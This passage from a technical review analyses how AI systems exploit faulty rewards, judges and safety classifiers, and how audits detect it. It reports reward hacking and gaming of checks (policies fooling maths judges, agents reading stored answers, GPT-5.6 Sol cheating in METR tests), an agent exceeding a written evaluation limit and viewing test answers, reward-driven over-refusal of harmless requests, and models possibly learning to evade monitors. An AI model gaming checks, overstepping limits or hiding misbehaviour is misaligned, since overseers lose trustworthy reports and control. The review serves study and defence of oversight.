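The theorem explains why the gain stops growing but not why it falls. The policy in the construction maximises the expected true reward given the comparisons, and a larger budget cannot make that policy worse. A trained reward model does not estimate the true reward as well as that expectation does, so the warning against a large budget depends on experiments like those of Gao and colleagues.

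Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each reward model on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, then used it to choose among $n$ answers, up to 8,192, to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model they recorded the highest gold score across all values of $n$. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variance in these peak scores when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference.

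The data clearly show slow growth, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well as its square root (99.0% against 99.2%), but the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger models. In practice, nobody can pick the best $n$ without access to the gold score. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they did not test whether the formula holds when training changes the policy.

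### Seven faulty checks and an exact standard

A gold model makes errors, and experiments that treat it as the truth cannot reveal them. Arunkumar and colleagues avoid this problem by using the task described earlier, in which a model explains the decisions of access-control rules. Each decision depends on ten features of a request. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can list every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true reward of an explanation combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites.

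They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against the exact check and against seven kinds of faulty check. Six of the faulty checks were programs, and the seventh used a language model. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs:

| Check used in training | Selection error | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
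| Cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | Little to learn from |
| Random flips, 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 | Slight loss |
| Random flips, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted signal |
| Random flips, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 | Diluted signal |
| Some features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| One rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
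| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | Little or no harm |

The sufficiency check produced the clearest exploitation. In the first run, the check's score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features, and in one late explanation it cited eight when three settled the decision. The explanations' word count did not rise, so a monitor that tracked length would have missed the padding.

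The decision-only check tests whether the explanation states the right decision, regardless of the reasons it gives. Almost every answer did so from the start, so all the answers in a group received the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. In a later replication, one decision-only run still lost as much true reward as the matching sufficiency run.

With random errors at 15% and 30%, the true reward ended below its starting value, roughly where padding left it. This is more damage than the term "diluted" suggests. The noisy checks' own scores ended below the true reward, so the policy was learning from bad labels rather than exploiting an inflated score.

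The checks that did little or no harm often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly. An error that shifts every score in a group equally has no effect on group-relative training.

The judge was a language model that read each explanation and reported which features it cited. At the start of training it scored the model's explanations too generously, at 0.884 instead of 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit it. The judge's low selection error was evidence against this, and the true reward from training against it ended level with that from training against the exact check. This was a single run, and the judge had only the easy task of identifying the cited features. The result offers little reassurance about a judge that decides for itself whether an answer is safe.

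Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the first set of runs with

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u ,$$

where damage is the true reward lost compared with exact training, $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which rewards differ within a group. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so errors on the lenient side cost more than twice as much. Both $s$ and $u$ can be measured before a full run, although here the fit came after the training.

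In a second implementation, the sufficiency check again reduced the true reward, but by less. The reward fell in all ten replication runs, and in seven it fell by more than two standard errors. The reductions ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and $\beta$ fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Changes to the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training did not explain the difference. The model's initial skill did matter in one comparison, where the reward barely fell when the model started at 0.672 but fell by 0.087 when the same model started at 0.764.

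Even an exact standard can favour padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained models on 14 real access policies, the padded explanations had the highest overall score. No model's explanations were less precise, but the padded ones cited nearly everything, which raised their recall enough to compensate.

### Judges that grade whole answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gave language-model judges a harder task. Each judge received a school maths problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to assess whether the solution was right. The policy's reward was the judge's estimated probability of "yes". The policies were small, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges stayed fixed. Wang measured accuracy independently, using the known answers to 200 held-out problems.

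Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. In the 11 where he recorded it, the judge accepted more answers after training, but accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points on average. Five combinations show the range:

| Policy | Judge | Accepted, start to step 150 | Correct, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
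| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

These figures give a lower bound on the hacked share. In the second row, even if the judge accepted every correct answer, at least 42% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start and at least 72% at the end. The theory of repeated use describes this rise in the hacked share.

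The wrong answers were usually fluent. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right until the last, which wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Accuracy on the training samples could also mislead an observer. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, but in the four that Wang checked, the rise came mostly from the policy giving its usual answer more consistently, not from solving more problems.

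Training on the correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge caused the lack of progress there. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. The judge fully explains the collapse to 2%, but not the smaller policy's flat accuracy.

Judges that ranked answers better before training were generally harder to exploit. Wang measured this ability with the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one. For right-or-wrong answers, this is one minus the selection error. The AUC had a rank correlation of $-0.69$ with the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the policy could later get past the judge. So selection error measured in advance was informative in this task, as it was in the access-control one. But even a good judge was far from safe, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16%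 to 22% of wrong answers at first and about half later in training.

Another possibility is that exploitation depends on the gap in ability between policy and judge. Two comparisons Wang planned in advance went against this. In one, the pair with the larger gap in the judge's favour reached the half-fooled mark 3.5 times sooner. But with only 12 combinations, he could not separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's accuracy. The judge was at least as large as the policy in all but one combination, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies more capable than their judges.

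### What a guarantee about learned harm is worth

In maths, an answer key shows when the judge is wrong. Safety training has no such key, so it matters who measures the harm. The cost model in Safe RLHF learns mainly from pairs of answers. If annotators consider $y^+$ more harmful than $y^-$, training adjusts the costs to raise

$$\sigma\big(\hat c(x,y^+) - \hat c(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

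This quantity depends only on the difference between the costs, so adding 10 to every cost would not change it. Dai and colleagues therefore added terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, so that a limit of zero is meaningful.

The multiplier $\lambda$ then acts as a price on measured harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that, for a fixed price, the best policy is

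$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,\hat c(x,y)}{\beta}\right) .$$

Raising $\lambda$ lowers the average measured cost, and the right $\lambda$ brings the average exactly to the limit, unless the limit was already met at $\lambda = 0$. If the cost model understates an answer's cost by $s$, the answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda s/\beta}$. With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, the factor is about 148. A larger $\lambda$ therefore suppresses the harm that the cost model detects, but also gives a greater advantage to answers whose harm it misses.

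Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. Their method first trains the policy under a stricter limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then samples answers to $m$ prompts kept out of training and computes an upper confidence limit on the average cost:

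$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s_c}{\sqrt m} .$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled costs, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution. The method returns the policy if $U$ is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. If the average is normally distributed and future prompts resemble the test prompts, the probability of returning a policy over the limit is at most $\delta$.

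But "over the limit" refers to the learned cost. The true average cost has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \mathbb{E}[\hat c] + \mathbb{E}[c - \hat c] .$$

The test limits only the first part. The second part is the cost model's average optimistic error on the answers the policy now gives, and training may have increased this error. A larger test set estimates the first part more precisely but does not measure the second. Chittepu and colleagues also left out the terms that Dai and colleagues used to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Without those terms, the cost model has no fixed zero, so an average below zero does not by itself mean that the answers are acceptable.

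The main test of the guarantee used the same cost model to decide whether a policy was safe. With $\delta$ set at 10%, there were no failures in 30 trials. If the trials were independent, this rules out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, but only for failures that the cost model can detect.

GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 prompts as an independent check. It rated Safe RLHF less harmful than the model before safety training on 77 prompts and more harmful on 6, so training against the learned cost seems to have reduced real harm. The high-confidence method beat Safe RLHF on 46 prompts and lost on 29, a difference that could still be due to chance. Because GPT-4 only compared pairs of answers, these results do not show how many answers were harmful.

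Applying the same statistical test to human verdicts on the final policy's answers would give a guarantee about harm as people judge it. Exact checks can therefore be useful even when they are far too expensive to run during training.

### Safety judges as rewards

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, against Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. The reward on harmful prompts was one minus this probability. To measure harm separately from the reward, they also scored the answers with two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, which had no influence on training.

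Lee and colleagues examined confident misses, harmful answers that the judge rates safe with at least 93% confidence. Some systems use a cheap judge for most answers and send the uncertain ones to a stronger judge, so a confident miss would never reach the stronger judge. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one.

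They tracked confident misses both as a share of harmful answers and as a share of all answers to harmful prompts. The two shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose that before training, 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge passes 15 of them, and that after training, 20 of 1,000 are harmful and it passes 5. Confident misses have risen from 15% to 25% of harmful answers but fallen from 1.5% to 0.5% of all answers.

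In all 11 runs with Jev's probability as the reward, Qwen3Guard found fewer confident misses among all answers after training, and the fall was significant in seven runs. In the main run, confident misses fell from 1.48% of answers to 0.54%. There was less harm after training, but what remained was mostly harder for Jev to detect.

Rounding the same judge's output to 0 or 1 reversed the result, and confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. This may be partly because rounding removes any reward for making an answer with a harm probability of 0.45 safer. Rounding also gave every answer in a group the same reward in 92% of groups on harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% for the unrounded probability.

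HarmBench, a standard benchmark that tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, would not have revealed the problem, because the rounded reward cut the success rate of attacks there from 28.7% to about 16%. However, the increase in misses is less certain than it looks. It was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and results from gpt-oss-120b showed no significant change on those prompts.

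When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the reward, the measured effect depended on which model judged the answers. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the rate of confident misses did not change significantly. With gpt-oss-120b, it rose in both runs, and in one the rise was significant, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard classed only 18 of 310 such answers as unsafe, so a study that relied on it alone would have missed most of them.

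Human reviewers labelled 200 answers from the end of two Jev runs and found much less harm than the measuring models had flagged. Of the answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, the reviewers judged 13.3% harmful. When both models rated an answer safe, the reviewers nearly always agreed. They confirmed that little harm remained in these runs, but they saw no early answers, so they could not confirm that harm had fallen.

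A stronger judge might not have helped with the remaining misses. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten confidently passed answers whose final human label was harmful. None of the ten had been called harmful by both reviewers, so some may be borderline cases.

### When the reward favours refusal

A model can exploit a safety check without producing harmful answers. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The rewards came from hand-written rules, not learned checks. The crudest rule scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. A better one also looked for keywords from a reference answer. A separate vision-language model with 235 billion parameters judged the results.

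With the crude rule, this judge classed 42.6% of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking, many of which refused harmless requests. The rate fell to 18.3% for a model with 32 billion parameters. The keyword rule reduced the rates to 25.5% and 11.9% respectively. Adding a simple check for visual evidence raised the smallest model's rate slightly, to 27.7%, because answers earned a reward for mentioning objects whether or not they were relevant.

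Yao and colleagues argue that training created new failures, because hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen. This doesn't prove the claim by itself, since some of the original answers could already have been hacks. Comparing answers before and after training gives better evidence. With the crude rule, the judge's average quality score for the smallest model fell by almost one point out of ten. The judge was a larger model related to the trained ones, so it may have shared some of their weaknesses.

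### From reward models to safety classifiers

The general mechanism should also apply to safety classifiers, because a fixed classifier repeats its mistakes as a fixed reward model does. Measuring how well the classifier ranks answers before training also seems worthwhile. That measure was informative for maths solutions and access-control explanations, and it is consistent with the result of rounding Jev's output. Rounding creates ties, which count as half an error, so it raises the selection error of a judge that mostly ranks answers correctly.

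The size and even the direction of the effect may not carry over, because the two kinds of task offer different ways to satisfy the check. Wang's small policies could not easily learn to solve many more problems, so writing persuasive wrong answers was the easiest way to earn more reward. A safety-trained policy can refuse, which satisfies the classifier and is also actually harmless. This may explain why harm fell in the experiments with Jev while accuracy fell in those with maths judges.

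Training favours refusal less strongly when a harmful answer can earn reward. Lee and colleagues gave no reward for helpfulness on harmful prompts, so breaking the limit brought no benefit. Safe RLHF does reward helpfulness on these prompts, and a detailed answer to a dangerous question may score highly. A policy keeps that reward if it can make the cost model rate the answer as safe. The results for Jev are therefore less reassuring for systems that combine a safety limit with a reward for helpfulness.

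The formula for the divergence budget counts only comparisons that are informative about the quantity of interest, and most comparisons of ordinary answers reveal little about harm. If only 1% of 300,000 comparisons involved harmful answers, the relevant number might be closer to 3,000, and the data would support a budget 4.6 nats smaller.

Finally, correct labels are harder to establish for safety than for maths. The two human reviewers in the Jev experiment agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Confident misses changed by only one or two percentage points, and with so much disagreement about what counts as harmful, a change that small can depend on who does the labelling.

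## Observations of systems in use

Reports from people who run optimisers for real work can show that a kind of exploitation occurs in practice, but they give little idea of how common it is. Unlike researchers in a controlled experiment, these people seldom know the right answers. They check only a few outputs carefully, so they do not know what share exploit the check. They report the failures they happened to notice, and subtle failures are easy to miss. They also rarely run the same system with both a faulty check and a better one, so it is hard to say how much harm a check caused.

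### Prompts rewritten to suit a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running agents that review contracts, check documents against company policy and rate code quality. A language model does each task by following a written prompt. A second model rewrites the prompt, and the software keeps the new version if the agent's pass rate on a set of test cases does not fall. The learned check is the judge, another language model that often decides what counts as a pass.

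In the policy work, the judge compared the agent's explanation of each decision with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation included boilerplate containing them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. These percentages are rough because each set had fewer than 20 policy cases and Wahi ran each test only once. However, chance is unlikely to explain a rise this large, since repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case.

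Wahi also used an optimiser to rewrite the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, so that its ratings would match reference ratings. The judge matched the reference rating exactly for 12 of the 15 code directories used for tuning (80%), but for only 28 of all 54 (51.9%). If the results for the 15 tuning directories stayed the same, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

Overfitting to the 15 directories probably explains part of this drop, but the source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers rated only those 15, and a model tuned to their ratings labelled the other 39, so for most of the set, "agreement" means agreement with another model.

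The same small numbers weaken one of Wahi's main recommendations. Four rewordings of the judge's rubric did not improve agreement across all 54 directories, whereas asking for the reasons before the score raised it from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that constraints on the output work better than advice in the prompt. But the rise amounts to five directories in a single run, and the final prompt matched only three more directories than the original.

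Some failures came from a software default or a data error rather than from the judge's assessments. In one early run, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was slightly closer to the human ratings than the original judge's erratic 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the software chose the broken prompt as the best. In another case, a data-loading error had marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant. The agent correctly objected to missing tax clauses, but its objections were scored as mistakes against the wrong labels, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

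Wahi provides something close to a controlled comparison for one kind of failure. Agents with access to files found stored copies of the expected answers and passed all 47 cases in a set of contracts. Without that access, the same agent passed 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the problem because one of the 47 cases had a faulty reference answer that no sensible reading of the contract could produce. Wahi now plants impossible cases and investigates any perfect score.

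In the current system, a language model reviews each proposed change to a prompt, but fixed rules and a fresh run of the test cases can overrule it. In about fifty rounds, the reviewer approved six changes that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the system reversed all six. Running the test cases takes far more computation than the other steps, however. In the one session with full records, it used about 45 million tokens (units of text), while diagnosing, drafting and reviewing a change used about 15,000.

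Wahi's log lists 13 interventions by the automatic safeguards, but that count includes the placeholder incident, which according to the same paper only a human audit caught. Wahi also did not run the same loop without the safeguards, so the log cannot show how much difference they made.

### Limits in writing and limits in software

An optimiser can also break the rules on how often it may use the costly evaluation. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) built software in which a coding agent improves another agent by editing its code. Each evaluation runs the edited agent on a whole set of questions, so the user sets a budget. To test whether written instructions would be enough, the researchers told one optimising agent to use no more than eight evaluations on the training questions and not to look at individual test questions, but enforced neither rule.

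The agent broke both rules. By its own count it ran nine evaluations, or ten including a repeat, and it argued that this was within the limit. It also displayed test questions and their answers. A second language model, acting as judge, flagged ten messages as violations, but six of them refer to the same breach of the evaluation limit. The written rules were slightly confusing, because they allowed eight evaluations on a validation set that did not exist.

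This run shows that a written limit does not guarantee compliance, though one run cannot show how often agents ignore such limits or whether clearer instructions would have worked. VeRO's software therefore counts evaluations and blocks any request beyond the budget, and file permissions prevent access to the test questions. The file permissions probably matter more, because a ninth evaluation gives an optimiser only slightly more opportunity to pick a lucky result, whereas an optimiser that has seen the test answers can make the final score meaningless.

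### When the exact check is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. The tests are ordinary programs rather than learned models, but they still give some wrong results. Many developers have nonetheless treated them as the exact check on programming ability.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

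These percentages do not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI picked the 138 that o3 often failed. That choice also made the engineers likely to find mainly tests that are too strict. If a problem's tests were so lenient that they passed incomplete fixes, o3 would probably have passed them consistently, and OpenAI would not have picked the problem.

Some passes were also doubtful because the models had seen at least some of the problems in training. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce original fixes or specific details of problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A remembered fix may be correct, but it is poor evidence that the model can solve a new problem.

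OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agents' review. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

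The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if only 200 tasks are broken, leaving 531 sound, at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. Lenient tests may explain some of these, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

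Reviewers also disagree about how many tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reviews the whole set and classifies 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That count excludes lenient tests, so it need not contradict OpenAI's.

Errors like these limit what audits can detect. If a full test suite passes incomplete fixes on a few per cent of tasks, a learned check can give the same result as the suite every time and still accept bad code. Auditors also cannot use that suite to confirm that the share of hacked solutions is below 1%.

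### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators who notice exploitation still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow as cheating.

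| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, although they come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It may also overestimate the model, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

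METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results and had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Cheap screening and costly second looks

A common way to save money is to run a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on suspicious cases. Anthropic has built such a cascade to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The optimisation pressure comes from people searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards. Both stages are learned checks, so even the second, though more accurate, is not exact.

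In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the previous generation's separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. This was harder to evade but needed 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer.

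| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost of a cascade is

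$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2 ,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange and $f$ is the fraction of exchanges that reach the second. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the cost of using the larger one on everything. The probe costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5%, which brings the total down to about 0.055, roughly eight times less.

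Anthropic says that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed, compared with 23.7% for the first version, and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from an earlier paper. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the fall is only about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer queries. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran in the background on real traffic, and it includes every query the system would have refused, harmful or not.

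The evidence on security is limited, despite the large number of attempts. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the attackers' rewards and questions changed. The results are consistent with a real improvement, but they cannot show that the probe made the cascade safer.

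Real traffic provides even less information about accepted errors, because nobody knows which accepted exchanges were harmful. The cascade adds to this problem because it accepts any exchange that the probe scores below the threshold, so about 94.5% of exchanges never reach the larger classifier. Suppose 100 exchanges are harmful and the probe scores 10 of them below the threshold. If the larger classifier catches 95% of the other 90, the system stops about 86, and even a perfect larger classifier would stop only 90.

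In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades, in which a first stage that uses little compute passes only the inputs it flags to a stronger classifier. On a fixed set of test cases, the cascades sometimes did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone, because the first stage removed some of its false alarms. They warn that this advantage may disappear if attackers can find prompts that the first stage reliably fails to flag. They also thought that probes might be easier to attack than separate classifiers, because a probe is part of the model being attacked. Anthropic later claimed that probes are harder to fool, but the later tests support this only indirectly, because attackers faced the probe and the larger classifier together.

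Reviewing escalated cases more carefully cannot reveal what the first stage confidently accepted. Finding that out requires checking a random sample of accepted exchanges, including those with low scores.

### Training against a monitor

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative. OpenAI's stated practice is therefore to hide the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) from the automated graders that help set the model's rewards. However, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

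METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR might be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer problems, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release cannot distinguish a model that has fewer problems from one that hides them, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

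## Detecting exploitation with spot checks

An audit is one exact check of an accepted item. It shows whether the item is correct, which a training record does not show. The auditor first has to decide which items to check.

### Which items to audit

An auditor should sample designs that the optimiser is currently producing and the check is accepting, rather than labelled data from before the optimisation. For example, sampling random designs would have revealed nothing wrong with the conformal margin that Thind and colleagues tested, although the margin covered a much smaller share of the designs the optimiser returned.

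Audits also go out of date during training. Suppose the hacked share was 1% over the first 900 audits and 20% over the latest 100. The average over all 1,000 is only 2.9%, which hides the recent rise. Using audits to correct training has a related problem. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, an update that makes accepted errors less likely under one policy may have less effect, or even the opposite effect, on a later policy.

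Audits are most likely to change a verdict when the check has low confidence in it. But auditing only those verdicts misses the errors that the check accepts with high confidence, as a cascade of classifiers does. If the optimiser learns to produce more of these errors, such audits may find fewer errors as exploitation gets worse.

The unit to sample depends on how people use the system. If every accepted answer goes to a user, the unit is one accepted answer. If an optimiser searches for hours and returns a single design, the unit is a whole search, so the auditor runs the optimiser on a new objective and checks the design it returns.

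### The chance of catching an error

If the hacked share is $q$, a randomly chosen accepted item is acceptable with probability $1-q$. The chance that $n$ independent audits catch at least one accepted error is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of audits needed:

| Hacked share | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
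| 2% | 35 | 149 | 228 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

An auditor who samples a small batch without repeats needs slightly fewer audits than the formula gives. In this report's first example, 10 of 9,035 accepted items were errors. The formula gives about 2,700 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but about 2,340 are enough without repeats.

The same formula shows what a clean result means. If $n$ audits find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the hacked share is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

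$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. At 95% confidence, 30 clean audits are consistent with a hacked share of up to 9.5%, and 300 clean audits with a share of up to 1%. These limits are the Clopper–Pearson upper bounds for zero violations.

The exact check may also miss errors. If it catches a fraction $s$ of the accepted errors it examines, each audit finds one with probability $sq$. The chance that $n$ audits find at least one becomes $1-(1-sq)^n$, and the upper limit on $q$ after a clean result rises to about $3/(sn)$. At a hacked share of 2%, a check that catches 80% of errors needs 186 audits instead of 149 for a 95% chance of finding one.

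If the exact check also wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of acceptable items, the share it flags is $r = sq + f(1-q)$, so

$$q = \frac{r-f}{s-f} .$$

With $s = 80\%$ and $f = 2\%$, a flagged share of 4% implies a hacked share of about 2.6%. False flags also make a single flag much less informative, because even with no accepted errors, 149 audits would have a 95% chance of producing at least one flag.

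These corrections assume that $s$ is known and applies to the errors that the optimiser finds. If a test suite never tests for some kind of mistake, $s$ is zero for that kind and no number of audits will reveal it. An estimate of $s$ from ordinary errors may therefore be too high. One way to check the estimate is to apply a stricter examination to a few items that passed the audit.

### Sampling high scorers more often

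Where breaking a limit pays, accepted errors tend to have high objective values, so an auditor can look there first. Suppose a check has accepted 10,000 items, of which 1,000 score highly on the objective. The high scorers include 80 accepted errors and the other 9,000 items include 20, so the hacked share is 1%. With 100 audits, the auditor could divide them as follows:

| Audits of high scorers / others | Chance of catching an error | Standard error of the estimated hacked share |
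|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 63% | 1.0 percentage point |
| 40 / 60 | 97% | 0.7 points |
| 80 / 20 | 99.9% | 1.0 point |

With the 80/20 split, about 6.4% of the audited items would be errors, which is not an estimate of the hacked share. To correct for the uneven sampling, the auditor weights each result by the inverse of its probability of selection. Let $h_i$ be 1 if item $i$ is an accepted error and 0 otherwise, let $p_i$ be the probability of picking it on a given draw, and let $N$ be the number of accepted items. An audit of item $i$ contributes $h_i/(Np_i)$, and the average contribution is right:

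$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{h_i}{N p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i = q .$$

In the 80/20 split, an error found among the high scorers counts as 12.5 items. An error found among the others counts as 450, which raises the estimated error rate by 4.5 percentage points. The split is therefore no better than uniform sampling for estimating the number of errors, although it is the best for catching one.

The weights work only if every item that could be an error has some chance of selection. An auditor who checked only high scorers would almost certainly catch an error, but would estimate a hacked share of 0.8% on average and learn nothing about the other 20 errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses the same weights to estimate how training should change to reduce accepted errors, and gives the same warning about items that are never selected.

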